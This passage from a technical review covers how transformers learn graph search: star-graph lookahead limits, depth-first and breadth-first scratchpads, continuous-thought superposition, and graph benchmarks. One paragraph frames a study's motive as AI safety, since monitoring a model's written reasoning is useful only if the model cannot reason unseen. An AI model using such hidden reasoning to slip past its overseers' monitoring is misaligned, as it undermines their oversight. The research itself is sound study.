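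A network can also be too narrow to hold the graph. Ma and Sojoudi point out that an exact depth-first search on N nodes must distinguish 2ᴺ possible sets of visited nodes, so the number of bits needed to record them grows at least in proportion to N. Cohen and colleagues' narrowest networks may have run into a limit like this. In the scaling runs, however, the one-hot codes must have made the vectors grow with the graphs. Widening the networks at 31 nodes didn't help.

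The remaining possibility is that suitable weights exist but training doesn't find them. A six-layer network had already learned 41-node graphs almost perfectly, so an eight-layer network is large enough to represent a solution at that size. Ma and Sojoudi's construction lets an eight-layer network look 33 steps ahead if its vectors are wide enough. Training is therefore the most likely cause of the failures in the scaling runs. This applies to graphs given in the prompt. When the graph is stored in the weights, more nodes can make the task easier, as Roy and Saparov found with ten chains.

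### A test that leaves out the easy examples

Balanced graphs mix short and long lookaheads, so a network can learn the short searches first and extend them. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed this help to find out how many steps of search a model can discover by itself. Their interest comes from AI safety, where checking a model's written reasoning is useful only if the model can't do the same reasoning without writing it down.

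They used star graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 chains, listed the edges in random order and asked the model only for the first node on the way to the goal. Each training run used a fixed number of chains and a fixed chain length. The length is the number of steps the model has to plan, and a model that can't follow the whole chain can only guess. The shortest length they tested was 3, because with length 2 the answer is the node next to the goal.

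Guessing is right more often when there are fewer chains, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where k is the number of chains. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An accuracy of 70 per cent gives a skill of 0.4 with two chains and 0.67 with ten. A model counted as reaching a length if it beat chance on at least one number of chains, at a significance level of 1 in 100,000.

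The smallest model, trained from scratch, had eight layers, one head per layer and 1.6 million parameters. Four Qwen models with downloadable weights and OpenAI's GPT-4o were fine-tuned. The table gives the longest chains each model learned when trained on chains of that length.

| Model | Training graphs per run | Longest chain learned | Numbers of chains solved at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
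| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | all |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | all |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The longest chain the models could solve grew by only two steps from the small transformer to GPT-4o. The number of nodes can't be the obstacle, because GPT-4o solved stars with ten chains of length 3 (31 nodes) but failed on stars with two chains of length 6 (13 nodes). Larger models did handle more chains. The small transformer failed with ten chains even at length 3, while all the fine-tuned models succeeded.

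Xu and colleagues attribute the small model's failure on ten chains to limited capacity, but their own tests don't fit that explanation well. Networks with four times as many vector entries, four times as many layers or eight times as many heads also failed. None of these changes got the small model to length 4, and some made length 3 harder.

The last column looks more like luck than a hard ceiling. GPT-4o solved length 5 with three chains and with five but not with four, and Qwen 3-8B solved length 4 with ten chains but not with two. Each cell is a single score, although Saparov and colleagues found large differences between runs that differed only in their starting weights. The bigger models also trained on far fewer graphs, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the ceiling. Trainin and colleagues' next-token models learned star graphs when trained on far more examples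 with a loss on the whole text, so the ceiling depends partly on the training budget.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Models trained directly on chains of length 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing, but some models trained only on length 5 handled those lengths at test time. So weights learned on length 5 can search farther, and training directly on the longer chains failed to find such weights. Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o stayed above chance up to length 8, though one passage implies length 9 for GPT-4o.

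When Qwen 2.5-7B, trained on chains of length 3, failed on longer chains, 95 per cent of its errors named a node on the right chain but too far along it. A model that was only guessing would name the wrong neighbour of the centre instead. These errors would occur if the model found the right chain by stepping back from the goal but stopped too early. For example, in the chain 1→2→3→4→5, with centre 1 and goal 5, the right answer is 2, but stepping back two nodes from the goal, as length 3 requires, gives 3.

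Two experiments that included the intermediate steps in training support the same interpretation. When the training text contained the whole path back from the goal, all the fine-tuned models learned chains of length 20 within about 20 weight updates. Xu and colleagues then trained the small transformer on such text and removed the written steps one at a time. By the end, it answered almost perfectly without writing any steps on two chains of up to length 6, twice the length it had learned without them. With three or more chains it still got no further than length 3, so this method doesn't remove every limit of the small network.

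The evidence about how the small model searches comes from its attention. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the last prompt token's attention on edges fell on the chain leading to the goal. With k chains, a model that ignores the goal would put about 1/k there. In failed runs the share was almost exactly 1/k, for example 0.25 with four chains. In successful runs with three or more chains, it was much higher. With four or five chains, the early layers in these runs attended to the goal and later layers to nodes closer to the centre. With two chains, the share stayed near one half even in a successful run, which they explain by elimination.

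This looks like the backward search that Brinkmann and colleagues traced in a model of similar depth. However, Xu and colleagues did not change any attention weights to see whether the answer depended on them. They also looked only at the last token, so they would have missed any merging of sets of nodes that other tokens did in parallel.

### Has scale helped since 2024?

OpenAI does not offer GPT-5.4 for fine-tuning, but Xu and colleagues could compare it with GPT-4o under identical prompts, with written reasoning switched off. This comparison gives a better view of scale than the table does. Given three solved examples, GPT-4o had a skill of at most 0.24 on chains of length 5, while GPT-5.4 scored between 0.70 and 0.92. GPT-5.4 beat chance up to length 7 and failed at 8.

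GPT-5.4's reported limit without examples is length 5, but that figure depends on a strict test with only 100 graphs per setting. At length 6 with ten chains, the model was right about 25 times out of 100, when guessing would give 10 and passing the test took 26. It did better than guessing at length 6 for every number of chains. So its ability declined gradually, and one generation of models added more than the reported gain of two steps suggests.

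Newer models are better at a related skill, answering questions that chain several facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-fact questions, such as naming the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died, and 34 per cent of three-fact questions. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than GPT-5.6 Sol. These questions mostly test recall of facts stored in the weights and don't involve choosing between branches, so they don't show how far GPT-6 Astra could search a star graph.

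With written reasoning, models can search much larger graphs. In one common test, GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of edges and must find the nodes at a given distance from a start node. Answers are scored by F1, which penalises both missing and wrong nodes. On prompts under 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS &lt;128k* lists GPT-5.2 at 0.94. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's own figures, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 91.1 out of 100 on prompts of 256,000 tokens, compared with 85.9 for the older Opus 4.8. On prompts of a million tokens, the scores are 79.4 and 68.1.

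A harder test shows that these scores don't amount to robust search. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) built graphs from scientific papers published after the models' training data ends, with an edge wherever one paper cites another. Each question asks whether one paper connects to another through a series of citations, which of several papers connects to a given one, or how many papers are connected to a given one. As in the balanced graphs, false trails as long as the true path lead away from the start, but here others lead away from the goal too. The prompts ran to 200,000 tokens, most of them unrelated text.

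Accuracy fell for all eight models as the paths got longer. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 83 and 87 per cent on paths of up to 16 papers and 59 per cent at 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75 per cent at 8 papers to 54 per cent at 32. On yes-or-no questions with paths of 16 papers or more, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen models answered "no" almost every time, so they did no better than guessing.

Another experiment suggests that some models stop searching before they reach the limit of their ability. When Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these" to multiple-choice questions where it was never correct, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 68 to 14 per cent and it wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 97 per cent. More reasoning effort raised Luna's accuracy only from 38 to 48 per cent, while making its responses eight times as long, and did not reliably help the other two models tested.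 Each setting had at most 100 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Accuracy also falls with size in other benchmarks. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, fell from 31.7 per cent exact answers on 10-node graphs to 0.5 per cent on 10,000-node graphs. They also note that many standard graph problems become nearly trivial once a model can write code, because Python libraries already contain the algorithms. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) reports that reasoning models lose accuracy as prompts grow, and that much of their output is self-checks that don't help.

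The 2024 forecast therefore looks roughly right for search within a single pass through the network. Larger models plan a few more steps, but none has yet been shown to do the long searches that path merging makes possible in a six-layer network. The forecast was too strong if read as a claim that future language models would be unable to search, since models that can write out their reasoning now handle graphs far larger than any in the 2024 experiments, though not reliably. Saparov and colleagues had allowed that much larger models might learn to search, and that training on easier problems first or looping the layers might help. Yao and colleagues later found that starting with easier questions reduces the training data needed but doesn't remove the problem, and Sesodia and colleagues found that looped networks learned over a wider range of settings.

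### What keeps a network on the plateau?

A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the right node a probability of about 37 per cent, roughly what a model gets by guessing among two or three neighbours of the start. Xu and colleagues found that their small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, and then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorise its training graphs. Fine-tuned models went through the same two stages. The plateau in the scaling runs is probably the first of these stages, although Saparov and colleagues did not report what their networks output there.

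The simplest explanation is that larger graphs just take longer. With a fixed budget of 236 million examples, the share of successful runs would fall towards zero even if every run would succeed eventually. Yao and colleagues found that the data needed grew exponentially with the number of facts to chain, and if graph search behaves similarly, modest increases in lookahead would exhaust any budget. But this explains the falling success rate without saying what makes the plateau so long, or why bigger networks don't shorten it. Three causes are plausible:

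| Possible cause | What should lengthen the plateau | What should shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| A search with one step missing earns nothing | longer lookaheads | starting from a network that already does short searches |
| The network has to pick the relevant edges out of many | more nodes, even with the same lookaheads | fewer irrelevant edges |
| The weight updates are too noisy or the wrong size | smaller batches | larger batches, and a learning rate tuned for each network |

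The first cause fits the results of Xu and colleagues well, but it can't fully explain the scaling runs, whose balanced graphs always included short lookaheads. The second fits the small transformer that could not even identify a neighbour of the centre on graphs with ten chains. The evidence for the third is indirect. The scaling runs and the successful run on 41-node graphs both made roughly 900,000 weight updates, but limited GPU memory meant that the scaling runs averaged each update over 256 graphs instead of 1,024. Saparov and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every network size, whereas the learning rate determined whether the 32-layer networks of Sesodia and colleagues learned at all.

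The original experiment can't separate these causes, because raising the maximum graph size also raises the number of edges, the prompt length and the longest lookahead. A better experiment would vary these independently. It could train the same eight-layer network on graphs of 31 and 61 nodes, each with lookaheads up to 7 or up to 15, with all prompts padded to the same length, and measure how many examples the network needs to leave the plateau from many different starting weights. If only the lookahead mattered, the main obstacle would be the missing partial credit, whereas an effect of the number of nodes alone would point to the search for relevant edges. Repeating the runs with larger batches would test whether noise is a cause.

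The comparison of network sizes also needs a learning rate chosen separately for each size. If larger networks then left the plateau sooner, the 2024 forecast would lose much of its experimental support.

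## Does it help to let the model search in several steps?

A model that has to name the first move immediately must do the whole search in one forward pass. If it could write down what it has explored so far, it could spread the search over many passes. On a memorized graph, writing out the intermediate nodes lets a model combine facts that never appeared together in training. When the graph is in the prompt, writing out only the correct path doesn't help with the first move, as the star-graph experiments showed, so the written steps have to include the wrong branches too.

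### Depth-first and breadth-first search

Take the small graph with edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 1→5 and 5→6, and suppose the start is node 1 and the goal is node 6. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes. It marks every node it visits, moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and otherwise backs up to the node it came from. If it always tries the lowest number first, it visits

`1 2 3 4 3 2 1 5 6`

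Breadth-first search keeps a frontier, the set of nodes it reached most recently, and expands all of them before going deeper. Here the frontier is {1}, then {2, 5}, then {3, 6}, which contains the goal. Depth-first search took eight moves and breadth-first search took two rounds, though each round can involve many nodes.

Neither method requires lookahead. Each step depends only on the edges of nodes already reached and on a record of which nodes those are.

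### Written steps that got harder with size

Saparov and colleagues tried two formats for the written steps. In the depth-first format, the prompt contains the graph and the nodes visited so far, and the model has to name the next new node. The list of visited nodes doesn't record backtracking. For example, to name 5 after `1 2 3 4`, the model has to work out that 4, 3 and 2 have no unvisited neighbours and that 1 still has one. The search backs out of three nodes, so the backtrack distance is 3. The researchers made all backtrack distances equally common in training.

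Models with three layers learned the task at every graph size tried, so the required depth does not seem to grow with the graph. But training became harder as the graphs grew. With graphs limited to at most 35 nodes, larger models learned from fewer examples, which they had not done on the original task. They still needed more computation in total because each example takes more computation to process.

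In a separate test on random graphs, where long backtracks are rare, a seven-layer model handled such backtracks badly. Inserting random amounts of blank padding between the visited nodes during training largely fixed this, presumably because it trained the model to look back over longer stretches of text. The padding didn't make large graphs easier to learn.

The other format, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited neighbour, then names such a neighbour. If the search has followed the edges 1→2 and 2→3, the model may select node 1 or node 3. If it selects 3, whose only unvisited neighbour is 4, it must then name 4. Four-layer models again became harder to train as the graphs grew, and larger models did no better on graphs of up to 45 nodes.

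The models learned to select but did poorly at naming the neighbour on large graphs. This is surprising, because selecting means checking every visited node, while naming a neighbour involves the edges of only one. A selection may have several right answers, which makes it easier to get right by luck. The failure fits better with networks having trouble picking the relevant edges out of a long list. A missing search step can't explain it, since neither selecting nor naming a neighbour requires looking ahead.

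### A scratchpad that worked

Amiri and colleagues had much more success with breadth-first search. Their models wrote out a queue of edges before saying whether one node can reach another in a random directed acyclic graph. The model copies every edge that leaves the start, then goes through the copied edges in order and copies the edges that lead on from each. It also writes a pointer to its current place in the queue. To decide whether node 1 reaches node 6, it would copy `1 2`, `1 5`, `2 3` and `5 6`, then stop and answer yes. The scratchpad's length grows in proportion to the edge list. This matches their lower bound for networks whose heads each read a single token, apart from the extra length needed to write out node numbers.

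The models had four layers and vectors of 256 entries, and were trained on graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. With the scratchpad, accuracy was nearly perfect at every size except 5 nodes, where it was about 90 per cent, probably because there are too few different graphs of that size to learn from. Without the scratchpad, the models did no better than chance except on the smallest graphs.

The models without a scratchpad are a weak baseline. They didn't even learn to answer no whenever the start has no outgoing edges or the goal has no incoming ones. This rule would beat chance, since it is never wrong about a connected pair. These models trained on at most 3.2 million graphs with one scored answer each, while the path-merging models of Saparov and colleagues trained on more than 200 times as many. The experiment shows that the scratchpad makes the task much easier to learn, but not that the task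 is impossible without one.

### Why the results differ

| | Depth-first list | Selection-inference | Breadth-first scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Saparov and colleagues | Saparov and colleagues | Amiri and colleagues |
| Layers | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| What the text records | visited nodes, without the moves back | visited edges | copied edges and a pointer |
| Training cases | every backtrack distance equally common | frontier size and number of neighbours spread evenly | random graphs |
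| Scored in each example | one node | one node | the whole scratchpad and the answer |
| Test | the next step | the next step | the whole search and the answer |

The pointer probably makes each step easier because it marks the edge to process next, whereas with the depth-first list the model has to work out how far to back up. Scoring the whole scratchpad also gives the model many more targets to learn from in each graph. The experiments changed the text, the data and the scoring together, so they can't show which change matters most.

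The results also disagree less than they seem to. Three-layer models did learn the depth-first task at every size, and the criticism is that they need more training as the size grows. Amiri and colleagues report accuracy after a fixed amount of training, so their results wouldn't show this increase until the models began to fail. Saparov and colleagues scored single steps rather than complete searches, in which one wrong step can spoil the rest.

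### Why one layer is too few for depth-first search

Ma and Sojoudi's constructions show that such a model normally needs two layers to find the one edge that leaves a given node, as in an induction circuit. With only one layer, the last token can't pick out that edge and has to collect a summary of all the edges instead.

The proof imagines two people writing the prompt together. Alice has a secret m × m grid of bits, and each cell becomes an edge. She writes the node where each edge ends, which is one of two nodes for the cell's column, depending on the bit. Bob writes the node where each edge starts. He chooses one cell and starts its edge at the node in the question, and he starts every other edge at the node for its row. A correct answer then reveals the bit in Bob's cell.

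An attention head adds up contributions from the tokens, and Alice can compute the total for her tokens without knowing Bob's choice. If she sent him these totals, he could finish the calculation for any cell. The totals must therefore contain about as much information as the whole grid. An m × m grid takes 3m + 1 nodes, so with 100 nodes it holds 33² = 1,089 bits, and the requirement grows with the square of the number of nodes. This limits how much information one layer can deliver to one token, not the number of parameters.

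### How two layers do it

Two layers avoid this cost. In layer 1, every token copies the token before it, so the 3 in `2 3` now holds the whole edge. The nodes the model has written do the same, so each holds one move of the search. Layer 2 then has two heads:

- The forward head adds a score c₁ to every node that the current node has an edge to, and subtracts c₁ from a node each time it appears in the written search. Negative totals become zero, which leaves only unvisited neighbours.
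- The backtracking head looks at the moves into and out of the current node. It adds c₂ to the node each move came from and subtracts c₂ from the node each move went to. A trip to a neighbour and back cancels out, leaving only the node from which the search first arrived.

Because c₁ is larger than c₂, the model backs up only when it has no unvisited neighbour to go to. On the example graph, with goal 6:

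| Written so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1 2` | c₁ for node 3 | c₂ for node 1 | 3 |
| `1 2 3 4 3` | nothing | c₂ for node 2 | 2 |
| `1 2 3 4 3 2 1` | c₁ for node 5 | nothing | 5 |

This works on any directed graph, including graphs with cycles. More layers would let the model look ahead before choosing a branch, but plain depth-first search doesn't need them.

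### Learning the search from one graph

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find this solution, under restrictive conditions. They fix the first layer and train only the weights that determine where the two heads of the second layer attend. All the training data comes from a single graph shape, a short chain that leads to a hub with several dead ends. The smallest version has seven nodes and the edges 6→5, 5→4, 4→1, 1→2 and 1→3, with the unreachable node 7 as the goal. The complete search from node 6 is

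`6 5 4 1 2 1 3 1 4 5 6`

and the loss covers the six moves `1 2 1 3 1 4` in the middle. Training averages over every way of renumbering the nodes.

This averaging makes the problem small enough to analyse. If the weights treat all node numbers alike at the start, they do so throughout training, and each of the four trained matrices has only two distinct values, as in the network of Ye and colleagues. Eight numbers are therefore enough to describe training. The proof shows that the signals for moving forward and for backing up both grow in proportion to the logarithm of training time, but the forward signal grows twice as fast, so the model learns to prefer an unvisited neighbour.

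The trained network then works on every directed graph with the same number of nodes, at every point of a valid depth-first search. One graph is enough because the learned rules only check whether node numbers match. The researchers tested 64,325 search positions from 300 random 16-node graphs. The network eventually chose correctly in all of them, but the last few took about 500 times as long as the rest. In those, the current node had both an unvisited neighbour and an edge back to the node the search had come from.

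The result doesn't extend to graphs with more nodes, because each node number needs its own entries in the weights. The starting weights also have to favour matching numbers slightly. If they are all equal, the backtracking head may never switch on. The proof doesn't establish how training time depends on the number of nodes, so it can't explain why larger graphs were harder for Saparov and colleagues' models.

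Reinforcement learning can lead to a similar division of labour between heads. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a model that explores a hidden tree and sees only its current node and whether that node is a wrong leaf or the goal. The model earns a reward only for reaching the goal, and an episode ends if it repeats a move from the same node. They prove that one head learns to avoid branches the model has already tried and the other learns to back out of wrong leaves. After training on trees of depth 1 and then depth 2, the model also searches deeper trees almost perfectly, but training on depth 1 alone isn't enough. Since the tree is not in the prompt, the model never has to find the right edge in a long list.

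### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

Written steps force the model to commit to one node at a time. Chain of continuous thought, or Coconut, avoids this by feeding the model's output vector, called a continuous thought, directly back in as the next input without first turning it into a token. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning by Superposition* that this lets a two-layer transformer carry out breadth-first search with the whole set of reached nodes in one vector.

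Their task names a start and two candidate nodes, exactly one of which is reachable, and the model has to say which. Let u_v be the embedding of node v, and suppose that all the embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. After c thoughts, the vector is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c,

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start. On the example graph, starting from node 1:

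| Thoughts | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.41 |

Each thought adds one step of reach:

1. In layer 1, the marker at the end of each edge copies the edge's two nodes into separate parts of its vector.
2. In layer 2, the current thought attends to every edge that starts at a node in the set. The match is the inner product of the thought with that node's embedding, which is zero for nodes outside the set.
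3. The head adds the nodes those edges lead to.
4. The feed-forward part removes very small weights, which are noise, and makes the others equal.

When the thoughts have covered the graph's diameter, the model compares how strongly the two candidates appear in the vector. The drawback is that the vector needs about as many entries as there are nodes, because the embeddings have to be at right angles to each other.

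Zhu and colleagues compare this with the best result then known for written steps, which took a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Ma and Sojoudi's construction has since narrowed the gap, because a depth-first search of N nodes takes at most 2(N − 1) moves. But in a binary tree with 1,023 nodes, nine thoughts reach every leaf, while a written depth-first search may take about 2,000 moves. On a single chain, the two methods need the same number of steps.

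### What trained models do with continuous thoughts

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model on questions that take three or four steps to solve. At each stage of training, the model produced one more thought and then had to name the next node on the correct path. It reached nearly perfect accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A two-layer model that wrote its steps in words scored about 75 per cent, no better than one that answered at once, and a 12-layer model with written steps scored 83 per cent.

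The written steps in this comparison contained only the correct path, so the model that wrote them had to identify the right branch before naming it, while the model with continuous thoughts did not. The experiment shows that continuous thoughts have an advantage over writing out a solution, but it doesn't show that they have one over writing out a search, which Amiri and colleagues' models did almost without error on their graphs.

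In layer 1 of the trained model, the edge markers copied their two nodes, as in the construction. The table shows the average attention in layer 2 to each kind of edge, summed over the heads. After k steps of search, frontier edges are those that start k steps from the start node, and correct-path edges are the frontier edges that lead towards the answer.

| Edges | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
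|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Start already reached | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The construction treats all reached nodes equally, whereas the trained model concentrates on the frontier and, increasingly, on the correct path. The thoughts follow the same pattern. Their inner products were higher with reached nodes than with others, higher still with frontier nodes, and highest with nodes on the correct path. The pattern was similar when the researchers trained the model on a random frontier node at each stage instead of the correct one. These measurements show that the thoughts contain several branches at once. One could test whether the model relies on these branches by subtracting a node's embedding from a thought and checking whether the search loses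 everything beyond that node.

### Why one correct path is enough to teach it

It may seem odd that a model trained to name one correct node ends up storing the whole frontier. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a simplified second layer that has one trainable number, μ, for how strongly a thought attends to edges that leave reached nodes. The score of a new node is then proportional to μ times the number of such edges leading into it. During training, μ changes in proportion to

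d − F(μ),

where d is the number of edges from reached nodes into the correct next node, and F(μ) is the average of that number over all nodes, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

A larger μ shifts probability towards nodes with many incoming edges, so F rises with μ. If the correct node has fewer incoming edges than some other node, μ stops growing when F equals d. The new nodes then keep comparable weights, and the thought contains all of them. If μ grew without limit, the model would put all its weight on the node with the most incoming edges, which may be on the wrong branch. In theory, μ does grow without limit when the correct node has the most incoming edges, or when the loss accepts any reachable node.

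As a two-layer model trained, the gap in attention scores between frontier edges and other edges grew for about 125 passes through the data and then levelled off, as predicted. With the loss that accepts any reachable node, the gap kept growing. The model scored 96.2 per cent on new questions, with node numbers shuffled so that they gave no clue to the answer. After training with two thoughts, it also expanded the frontier correctly in a third and a fourth before training on them.

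The simplified layer can't explain the preference for the correct path. Its one number measures only how strongly the model follows edges, so the layer can't favour one frontier node over another with the same number of incoming edges.
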